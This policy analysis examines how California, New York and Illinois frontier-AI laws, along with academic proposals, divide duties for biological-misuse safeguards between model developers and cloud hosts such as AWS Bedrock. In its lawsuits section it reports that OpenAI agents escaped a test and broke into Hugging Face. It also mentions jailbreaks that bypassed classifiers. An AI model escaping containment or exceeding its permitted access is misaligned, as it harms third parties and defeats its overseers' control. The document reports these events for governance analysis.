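All three states require a frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model". The clause is not limited to the developer's own models. Read literally, it would require Amazon to publish a report whenever it put a new Claude model on Bedrock, but a cloud company that has not developed a frontier model would not have to publish one for hosting the same Claude model.

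Legislators probably didn't intend this, because a large developer's report has to summarise risk assessments made under its own safety framework, which covers only its own models. The literal reading would also achieve little for biological safety. The report lists details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and publishing one would not oblige AWS to run a classifier.

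New York's registration rules contain a similar ambiguity. Only large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, but the penalty clause applies to "any person" who does these things with a "large frontier model" without the required statement. AWS operates Claude in the ordinary sense of the word. However, the Act requires no statement from other companies and never defines a large frontier model, so the clause most likely covers only companies that already had to file. The penalty is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is a small sum for Amazon.

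The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version the governor signed, has almost the same clause. New York's new AI office can make rules under the RAISE Act and could clarify this quickly.

### Customers who tune a model

The 10^26 operations include the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". That wording raises the question of whose computing counts when a customer does the fine-tuning.

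The small tuning run in the EU example took 6×10^20 operations, about 170,000 times less than the American threshold. If the computing used to train the original model also counted toward the tuned copy, that customer would still have trained a frontier model, as would anyone who tuned one with even ten examples. California and New York seem to rule this out, because their definition of a developer requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing to reach the threshold, and the customer used far less. The engrossed Illinois bill lacks those words, which leaves slightly more room for argument. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises that buying AI does not by itself make a business a developer, but that fine-tuning needs closer assessment.

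A much larger tuning run is harder to classify. Suppose one company publishes the weights of a model that took 8×10^25 operations to train, and a second company tunes it with another 3×10^25. The total is 1.1×10^26, so the result is a frontier model. The first company never trained a frontier model, and the second trained one while supplying less than a third of the required computing.

If only a company's own computing counts, this model has no frontier developer, and no company has any duties for it. If the total counts, the second company has all the duties. The legislators presumably wanted the total to count, since they included fine-tuning in the sum. The second company would also be the provider under the EU's one-third rule, because its run used 37.5% as much computing as the original. Few companies could afford such a run, so the gap is small for now.

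Whether an ordinary tuned copy needs a new report depends on the original developer's own rules. A large developer must explain in its framework how it decides that one of its models has changed enough to need one. OpenAI could therefore treat customers' tuned copies as modified versions of its models, or decide that they don't qualify.

### What the developer owes when someone else runs its model

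The three laws address biological weapons through their definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes incidents in which the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a biological weapon.

A large developer must publish a framework that includes how it tests for such capabilities, reduces the risk and uses outside assessors. None of the three laws mentions classifiers, logs or customer checks, and none sets safeguards for a cloud company that hosts someone else's model. The developer chooses its own safeguards and must then follow its framework. New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first failure and up to $3 million for each later one, and the engrossed Illinois bill sets the same limits.

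Anthropic would be in breach if it had committed in its framework to running biological classifiers on every platform and they weren't running on Bedrock, even though AWS ran the servers. If the commitment covered only Anthropic's own API, the same failure on Bedrock might break no rule. This gives developers an unfortunate reason to promise less, although promising very little would attract attention from regulators and customers.

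SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. In 2025, before the law applied, Anthropic gave an assurance that its classifiers were consistent across other companies' systems. If it repeated that assurance now and the assurance proved wrong, Anthropic could defend itself by showing that it had acted reasonably and in good faith. An explicit confirmation from AWS might well be enough to show this, so Anthropic has a reason to ask for one.

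The definition of "deploy" excludes making a model available to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. This exclusion seems to cover the contractors who used Claude for almost a year without biological classifiers. The laws still partly cover such work, because the frameworks must address risks from a developer's internal use of its models, but a developer can start the work without publishing a transparency report.

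The definition of catastrophic risk has exceptions too. One covers lawful activity of the federal government, which would help Anthropic if anyone questioned the lack of classifiers on Claude Gov. Another covers information publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same information, but not a competitor's chatbot. Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks is more lenient on this point because it also takes into account what other AI models can do.

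New York's RAISE Act also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or company is responsible for the harm. In the Bedrock case, Anthropic could argue that AWS had failed to install a repaired classifier, or that the app's builder had ignored repeated warnings. That argument wouldn't make AWS or the builder liable under the Act, which gives private parties no right to sue over violations. But the Act leaves duties under other laws in place, so victims could still bring an ordinary negligence claim against any company in the chain.

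### Reporting a biological attack

If someone uses the exam-revision app to get expert-level help with a toxin and seriously injures 60 people, Anthropic must report the incident. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has a reasonable basis to believe that such an incident has occurred (for Illinois, Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). If the incident still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

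AWS may have the conversation and the builder may know the user's name, but these laws don't require either to tell Anthropic or the state, though they could do so voluntarily. California and New York both let members of the public report incidents through the same official channel as developers, so an AWS reviewer who connected a flagged conversation to the attack could use it.

A smaller attack would probably not be reportable under the American laws. The single death in the EU example would require a report to Brussels, but it is far below the American threshold for a catastrophic risk. Blocked attempts are not reportable either, because the category that covers biological weapons requires actual harm. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one of the changes that narrowed SB 53 was to limit certain kinds of incident to those that hurt someone. None of the five biology cases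 that Anthropic published would have required a report.

California's law and the engrossed Illinois bill encourage reports about models below the 10^26 threshold for training compute but don't require them. The bird flu researcher used two of Anthropic's weaker models. If both fell below the threshold, neither measure would have required Anthropic to report even a disaster.

### Enforcement in New York and Illinois

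In New York, large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register through a new state portal by 1 January, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The Act requires a disclosure statement to list the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not the cloud companies and aggregators that sell the model. The state's AI office can add to that list and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could probably, without new legislation, ask each large developer to state which biological safeguards run on which platform. A developer could easily collect this information if its assurances about other companies' systems are accurate.

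New York has also launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help review developers' frameworks. It would be a sensible place to compare one model's biological safeguards across several sellers.

Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring independent audits. Under the engrossed bill, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor must receive all the materials reasonably needed, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If Anthropic's framework made a promise about safeguards on Bedrock, an auditor would want proof that Anthropic had kept it. Some of that proof is on AWS's servers, and the bill does not require a host to open its systems to another company's auditor. Anthropic would need to secure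 that access in its contract with AWS.

These laws may not last in their present form. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* points out that New York's law conflicts with the Trump administration's wish for one federal law instead of many state laws. For incident reporting, all three states already let developers follow a federal standard instead if the state accepts it as equivalent.

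### Federal proposals and guidance

Earlier proposals included duties for cloud companies, mostly to find out who was training models. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. They would also have needed to be able to shut down any resources used to train an advanced model, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

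In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025. Even as proposed, the rule was a poor fit for biological misuse of a finished model because it dealt with rented computing power, and someone who buys answers from Claude through Bedrock isn't renting a computer to run their own software. The rule also would not have covered American customers or the users of their apps.

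The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards, has addressed misuse more directly. In January 2025 it published a second draft of AI 800-1, its voluntary guidance on managing misuse risk. The draft is mainly for developers, but it also discusses what other companies in the supply chain can do, and an appendix applies the advice to chemical and biological misuse.

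On 30 June 2026, as the US government lifted the export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, and to hand over the repaired safeguards for independent testing. Anthropic connected this work to a 2 June executive order on advanced AI, which, among other things, set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

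Early access lets officials test whether a classifier works, but a test before release can't show whether every cloud company later runs it. Anthropic could extend its promise by giving officials test accounts on Bedrock, Google Cloud and Foundry. Anthropic also called for binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers, but did not ask for equivalent duties on the companies that host their models.

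| Measure | Status | Who has the main duties | A company that only hosts the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Binding since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers | No duties |
| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Probably no duties |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Binding in stages from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers | Probably no duties |
| Anthropic's promises to the US government | Voluntary, June 2026 | Anthropic | No promises |
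| NIST AI 800-1 | Draft guidance, January 2025 | Nobody | Suggestions only |
| Commerce Department's customer checks | Proposed in January 2024 | Cloud companies | Identity checks on foreign customers who rent computing |

### Lawsuits by California and British Columbia

A government can also sue under general laws that do not distinguish between developers and hosts. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

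The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading people about its safety. It also claims that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance, a harm that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders, repayment of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. No court had ruled on either claim when the article appeared, about a day after the filing.

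OpenAI told CBS News that the California attorney general's suit over the Hugging Face hack appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the case as a test of whether AI providers' safeguards are adequate.

The case may not settle anything about intermediaries, because OpenAI trained the models and ran the tests, and Hugging Face was the victim, not a seller of the models involved. The complaint includes placeholders for 100 further defendants, but California lawyers add these routinely, and there is no sign that the state has a cloud company in mind.

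The legal theory could still matter to hosts, because neither claim depends on who trained the model. If a court accepts that running a dangerous model without proper safeguards can be a public nuisance, a later attorney general could make the same argument against a cloud company that served a model with its biological classifier switched off. That case would be harder to win, because the state can point to an actual break-in at Hugging Face, while a missing classifier may never have hurt anyone. A cloud company that had advertised safeguards it didn't run would be easier to sue under the Unfair Competition Law.

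The Canadian province of British Columbia has also sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The shooting did not involve biology, but a similar claim could follow a biological attack if a company had seen the attacker's questions and had not reported them.

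On ChatGPT, OpenAI trains the model, runs it and holds the user's account, so only OpenAI could be blamed for a failure to warn. On Bedrock, AWS staff may read a flagged conversation with Claude Fable that Anthropic never sees. If courts come to expect a warning from whoever knew about the danger, that duty would fall on AWS, even though the frontier-model laws give it no duties as Claude's host.

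## Arguments about who should carry the duty

The EU and three American states put their main duties on the company that trained the model. Several groups of researchers have argued for dividing these duties differently. They were mostly writing about training runs, fine-tuning or AI agents, so applying their arguments to biological safeguards on a service like Amazon Bedrock takes some extrapolation.

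### The developer on every route

The main argument for making the developer responsible wherever its model runs is that it knows better than a cloud provider or an app builder which biology questions are dangerous. Anthropic, for example, trained Claude, tested it for dangerous capabilities and built its classifiers, so it should know this better than AWS. Williams and colleagues also give practical reasons to start with developers. Developers generally have the money and staff to reduce risks, and several already monitor for misuse, so a law could make existing practice compulsory without regulating thousands of other companies.

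Under the rules they suggest, a developer might have to test how customers could modify its model, vet customers before allowing modifications, and leave a safety margin for likely changes. They also warn that a developer responsible for its customers' changes may ban modifications outright, or store customers' conversations for long periods to protect itself.

The main difficulty is that the developer often cannot see what is happening. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that no company in an AI supply chain sees all of it, and that putting the whole burden on one makes it liable for things it can neither know about nor control. They mainly have in mind regulated businesses, such as banks, that use AI agents, but a developer can be in the same position. For example, Anthropic might not find out for weeks that AWS had failed to install a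 repaired classifier.

A supporter of developer responsibility can reply that Anthropic chose to sell through AWS and can set conditions. Reed and colleagues describe how such conditions work in British finance. When a bank outsources its computing, the Financial Conduct Authority requires the bank to make sure its supplier discloses serious problems, cooperates with the regulator, and gives the bank, its auditors and the regulator access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering contracts written for financial firms.

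A law on biological safeguards could work the same way. Anthropic would be responsible to the government, and its contract with AWS would require AWS to do its part of the work. AWS might refuse such terms if only one developer asked for them, but refusing would be much harder if the law required every frontier developer to ask.

### Cloud platforms as gatekeepers

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that companies supplying large amounts of computing power should have legal duties of their own. They would have to protect models from theft, keep records, verify who their customers are and what they are doing, and cut off those who break the rules. Airlines already check passengers' identities and refuse to board some, and banks run similar checks to prevent money laundering. Far fewer companies can supply computing for frontier models than can run a bank,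 so a government could oversee much of the industry through a handful of firms.

Heim and colleagues want these duties to complement rules for developers. They focus on AI companies that rent thousands of chips, and they exclude services that sell access to ready-made models, as Bedrock does. They say only that the same roles could help if a government wanted to regulate such services. Their American case study relied on an executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

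Their argument is in one respect stronger for Bedrock than for the companies they studied. They considered it highly feasible for a cloud company to close an account, but thought such a company could not yet act against a particular model's dangerous behaviour without looking at the customer's code or data, which a company that rents out chips would not normally do. On Bedrock, AWS runs the model and handles the prompts itself, so it is limited mostly by its privacy promises.

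The more serious worry is that a cloud provider may have a conflict of interest. Heim and colleagues point out that Google runs its own data centres and that Amazon has close financial ties to Anthropic, as Microsoft does to OpenAI. They warn that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting. AWS also makes money when people use Claude. But Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass, which led to a costly suspension. That single case is weak evidence of how cloud companies would behave in general.

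They propose regulating the gatekeepers too, through outside inspections, a whistleblower scheme, possibly licences, and competition law that limits the closest partnerships. They also warn that customers could move to countries with looser rules, and so call for international agreement. One option they discuss is making access to advanced chips conditional on a country's oversight of its cloud companies.

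A newer British scheme comes closer to regulating hosts directly. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if a failure in its services could threaten the financial system. The company must then assess itself every year, test how it would cope with emergencies and take part in incident exercises. Reed and colleagues expect the few large model suppliers to become candidates for designation. A government could copy the scheme for platforms that host models with heightened biological safeguards, but Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators have the expertise to make good use of what suppliers tell them.

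### Duties for companies that modify models

Williams and colleagues also consider direct duties for downstream developers, which they define as anyone who changes another company's model by fine-tuning it or adding scaffolding (software that organises the model's work and may give it tools). Direct duties would let a regulator act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer. They would also close a loophole, since a developer banned from tuning its model on certain data could otherwise set up a subsidiary to do it.

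Small modifications to a model can have large effects. Williams and colleagues cite research by Davidson and others, which found that most techniques for improving a finished model raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computing would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and a change that small would fall below the EU's one-third threshold.

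They are nonetheless cautious about regulating these companies. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows modifications, grew from more than 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of the year. Compliance would cost small firms proportionally more, and some might ignore the rules because no regulator could check them all. Modifiers also have limited knowledge of the underlying model. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of a modified model causing concrete harm, although they note that such harm is hard to trace.

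They therefore recommend voluntary guidance first, together with duties on the original developer, and direct duties later for a small group of modifiers if needed. To find that group, a regulator could ask three questions:

- Is the original model already subject to regulation?
- Did the modifier knowingly or deliberately change the safeguards in a significant way?
- Does the modifier have another reason to think the risk could be unacceptable, such as a warning from the developer or a large improvement at high-risk tasks?

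A modifier would be covered if the answers to the first question and at least one other were yes. A covered modifier would have to register and show either that the risk was acceptable or that it had dealt with the risk.

A vaccine company whose tuned model became much better at virology would probably be covered. The builder of the exam-revision app probably would not, even if tuning on marking schemes had accidentally weakened the model's refusals, because the builder would have no reason to suspect that this had happened. That seems fair to the builder, but it means somebody else has to test the tuned model.

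The proposal by Williams and colleagues does not cover aggregators that forward requests unchanged. It also does not cover AWS when it only hosts a model, because they leave the regulation of hosts to future research. Neither this proposal nor the one by Heim and colleagues therefore covers AWS when it sells access to Claude, even though AWS holds the text and the account.

### Duties that follow information and ability

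*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide from the University of California, Berkeley, assigns tasks according to what an organisation knows and can do or learn to do, rather than what type of company it is. It recommends that an organisation take on a task if it has the information, the capability or the opportunity to develop the capability, and has either enough of these to act usefully or substantially more than others in the chain.

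Under the guide, developers' tasks include running tests that need direct access to the model and taking precautions against foreseeable misuse. Companies that build applications should assess the risks of their own use, ask the developer for any information they lack, and report serious problems back to it. Companies that substantially fine-tune a model should consider following the guidance for developers as well. The guide has no separate list for cloud platforms, but the general rule would give AWS some tasks on Bedrock because AWS has the text and can act on it.

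Reed and colleagues reach a similar view. They would divide responsibility according to how much each company contributes to the risk, what it knows, what it controls and how able it is to prevent harm. The regulated business that uses the AI would remain primarily responsible.

This approach can reward companies for monitoring less. Reed and colleagues observe that a company that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance, while one that monitors thoroughly creates evidence against itself. AWS's customer agreement already has this weakness, because it requires a builder to suspend an end user only once the builder knows of a violation.

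The wording of the Berkeley guide partly solves the problem, because a platform that could have counted biology flags but decided not to still had the "opportunity to develop capability". But almost any company could develop a biological classifier if it spent enough money, so a regulator would need to specify how much effort it expected from a small app builder and how much from Amazon.

### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

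Economists who study law make this idea more exact by arguing that a duty should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, often called the least-cost avoider. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the idea famous in his work on accidents. The cost includes the burden on everyone affected, including biologists who lose access to legitimate help, and a low-cost measure counts only if it works.

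Suppose it costs $10 million to develop a good classifier for blocking biological misuse and $500,000 to connect it to a cloud platform. If the model's developer builds one and four platforms connect it, the total is $12 million. If each platform builds its own, the total is at least $40 million, and all four have to repair their classifiers after every new jailbreak. The developer should therefore build the classifier, but whoever runs the model can apply it to the traffic most cheaply.

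An app builder or cloud company that already has a customer's name and payment details can check the customer's identity with little extra work. Deciding whether a laboratory needs a model's help with dangerous virology is harder, and four platforms would duplicate work if each investigated the same laboratory. The developer could investigate once and tell each platform the result.

Which party can most easily detect a pattern of suspicious requests depends on how the requests are spread out. AWS can most easily search a single Bedrock account, Anthropic can best combine flags on Claude from several clouds if the clouds share them, and OpenRouter can best follow one of its accounts across different developers' models.

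The app builder can usually suspend a single user with the least disruption to others. But the builder may be the attacker or may ignore warnings. The cloud company or model developer then has to act, even though more innocent people lose access.

The table applies each position to the four tasks. The entries are inferences, because none of the authors assigns these particular tasks.

| Position | Blocking | Vetting | Pattern detection | Suspension |
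|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer on every route | Developer, which requires hosts to run its classifier | Developer | Developer, using data it obtains from hosts | Developer, which instructs hosts |
| Cloud platform as gatekeeper | Cloud platform | Cloud platform | Cloud platform | Cloud platform |
| Duties for modifiers | Modifier for its own version, alongside the developer | Modifier for its own users | Modifier for its own version | Modifier for its own users |
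| Information and ability | Developer and host | Every party that knows something useful about the user | Every party with a useful history | Every party able to act |
| Cheapest prevention | Developer builds, host runs | Seller checks identity, developer checks the need for biology access | Whoever has the most complete relevant history | Builder, or the host if the builder fails |

The company that can act most easily may not want to. If AWS suspends a large aggregator, AWS loses the revenue, but society loses much less because most of the aggregator's customers can buy the same model elsewhere. A legal duty is useful in such cases, where acting hurts the company more than it hurts society.

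The economic idea works less well when two companies must both act to prevent misuse. If Anthropic repairs a classifier but AWS never installs the new version, the repair has no effect on Bedrock. Making only one of them liable would give the other less reason to do its part.

### Whether shared duties let everyone relax

Sharing a duty may lead each company to assume that another is acting. A cloud company might expect the developer's classifier to catch dangerous questions, while the developer expects the cloud company to review suspicious accounts. Reed and colleagues describe a related problem, accountability fragmentation, in which several companies contribute to an outcome and no single one can reasonably be held responsible for all of it.

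Whether sharing the duty improves detection depends on how much each company relaxes. Suppose a company with sole responsibility would notice 60% of serious attempts. If three companies share the duty and their failures are independent, together they would notice about 94% if each still notices 60%, but only about 49% if each relaxes and notices 20%. They would match the single company if each noticed about 26%.

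Three companies can therefore be much less careful before sharing the duty becomes harmful. But their failures may not be independent, because one jailbreak can defeat all three if they rely on Anthropic's classifier. Sole responsibility doesn't guarantee care, since Anthropic controlled the platforms where its biological classifiers were off for almost a year.

The calculation also concerns detecting misuse attempts, which several companies can usefully do at once. It would be a poor guide to suspension, which someone has to decide on. Companies could share the monitoring while one of them remained responsible for making sure someone acts.

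### Whether one company can answer for text it may not read

This objection to making the developer solely responsible is much stronger for pattern detection than for checking classifiers. A developer can check a classifier with test prompts, without reading customers' conversations, but pattern detection depends on customers' real requests. Where customers review their own flags, for example, Anthropic has to trust their account of what the text contained.

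The law sometimes holds an organisation responsible for a process it does not fully understand. Reed and colleagues give the example of the Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no person had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this argument because an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its results is responsible for them.

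Anthropic similarly decides which platforms may sell Claude. The comparison is imperfect because the tax authority could have switched off or examined its own system, while AWS controls what happens on its servers. Reed and colleagues also find that regulators soften such strict duties in practice by treating organisations that follow their guidance more leniently, which brings the duties closer to due diligence.

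For Anthropic, due diligence might mean testing every platform, securing the contractual rights it needs and withdrawing a model from a platform that would not cooperate. If Anthropic had done all this, punishing it for one hidden conversation would be harsh.

### Remedies and who supports them

All three broad proposals for sharing the work depend on a written record of who does what. Barrett and colleagues recommend documenting roles and lines of communication inside each organisation. They suggest that a risk team and an internal audit team, both separate from the research team, report to the board. Heim and colleagues want formal rules on when cloud companies may cut off developers and a clear division of authority between government and industry.

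For Claude on Bedrock, a written allocation would also need to specify who takes over if the company responsible for a task does nothing. Reed and colleagues see contracts as one way to divide such work, but warn that commercial secrecy limits what companies tell each other. Buyers also have to know what to ask for, and regulators could help by publishing a list of information that companies should request.

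Independent checks have fairly wide support. Barrett and colleagues want developers to give auditors the information they need, and Heim and colleagues want governments to inspect cloud companies. Neither group specifically proposes auditing the biological safeguards on a hosted model. The British outsourcing rules would be a useful precedent, since an auditor hired under Illinois's law may need access to AWS's systems, and the law doesn't provide that access.

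Companies could also share information about threats. Barrett and colleagues suggest that application companies consider reporting serious problems to information sharing and analysis organisations (industry bodies that circulate warnings among their members). Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies share information in ways that protect privacy, so that a developer cannot hide a large training run by splitting it among several clouds. The same method might help connect biology flags spread across several platforms, although matching individuals would raise greater privacy concerns than matching large companies.

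Biosecurity organisations offer some support too. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel welcomes Anthropic's publication of its misuse cases and notes that the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. He does not argue for making such sharing compulsory or say which company should be responsible for it. Reed and colleagues go further, concluding that regulation will have to require much more information-sharing along the chain.

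Most proposals for incident reporting connect two parties at a time. Barrett and colleagues want application companies to tell the original developer about serious incidents, including near misses, which most existing reporting duties leave out. Williams and colleagues would have developers encourage such reports and warn anyone whose changes to a model seem to have increased the risk. Heim and colleagues want formal channels between cloud companies and regulators, and suggest that a cloud company could report only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

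A common channel would bring these reports together. If the same biological jailbreak appeared in three apps whose builders buy access to Claude through different clouds, each builder might dismiss it as an odd conversation, but anyone who received all three reports would have good reason to investigate. The channel would still need an owner with the power to make developers and hosts act on the reports.
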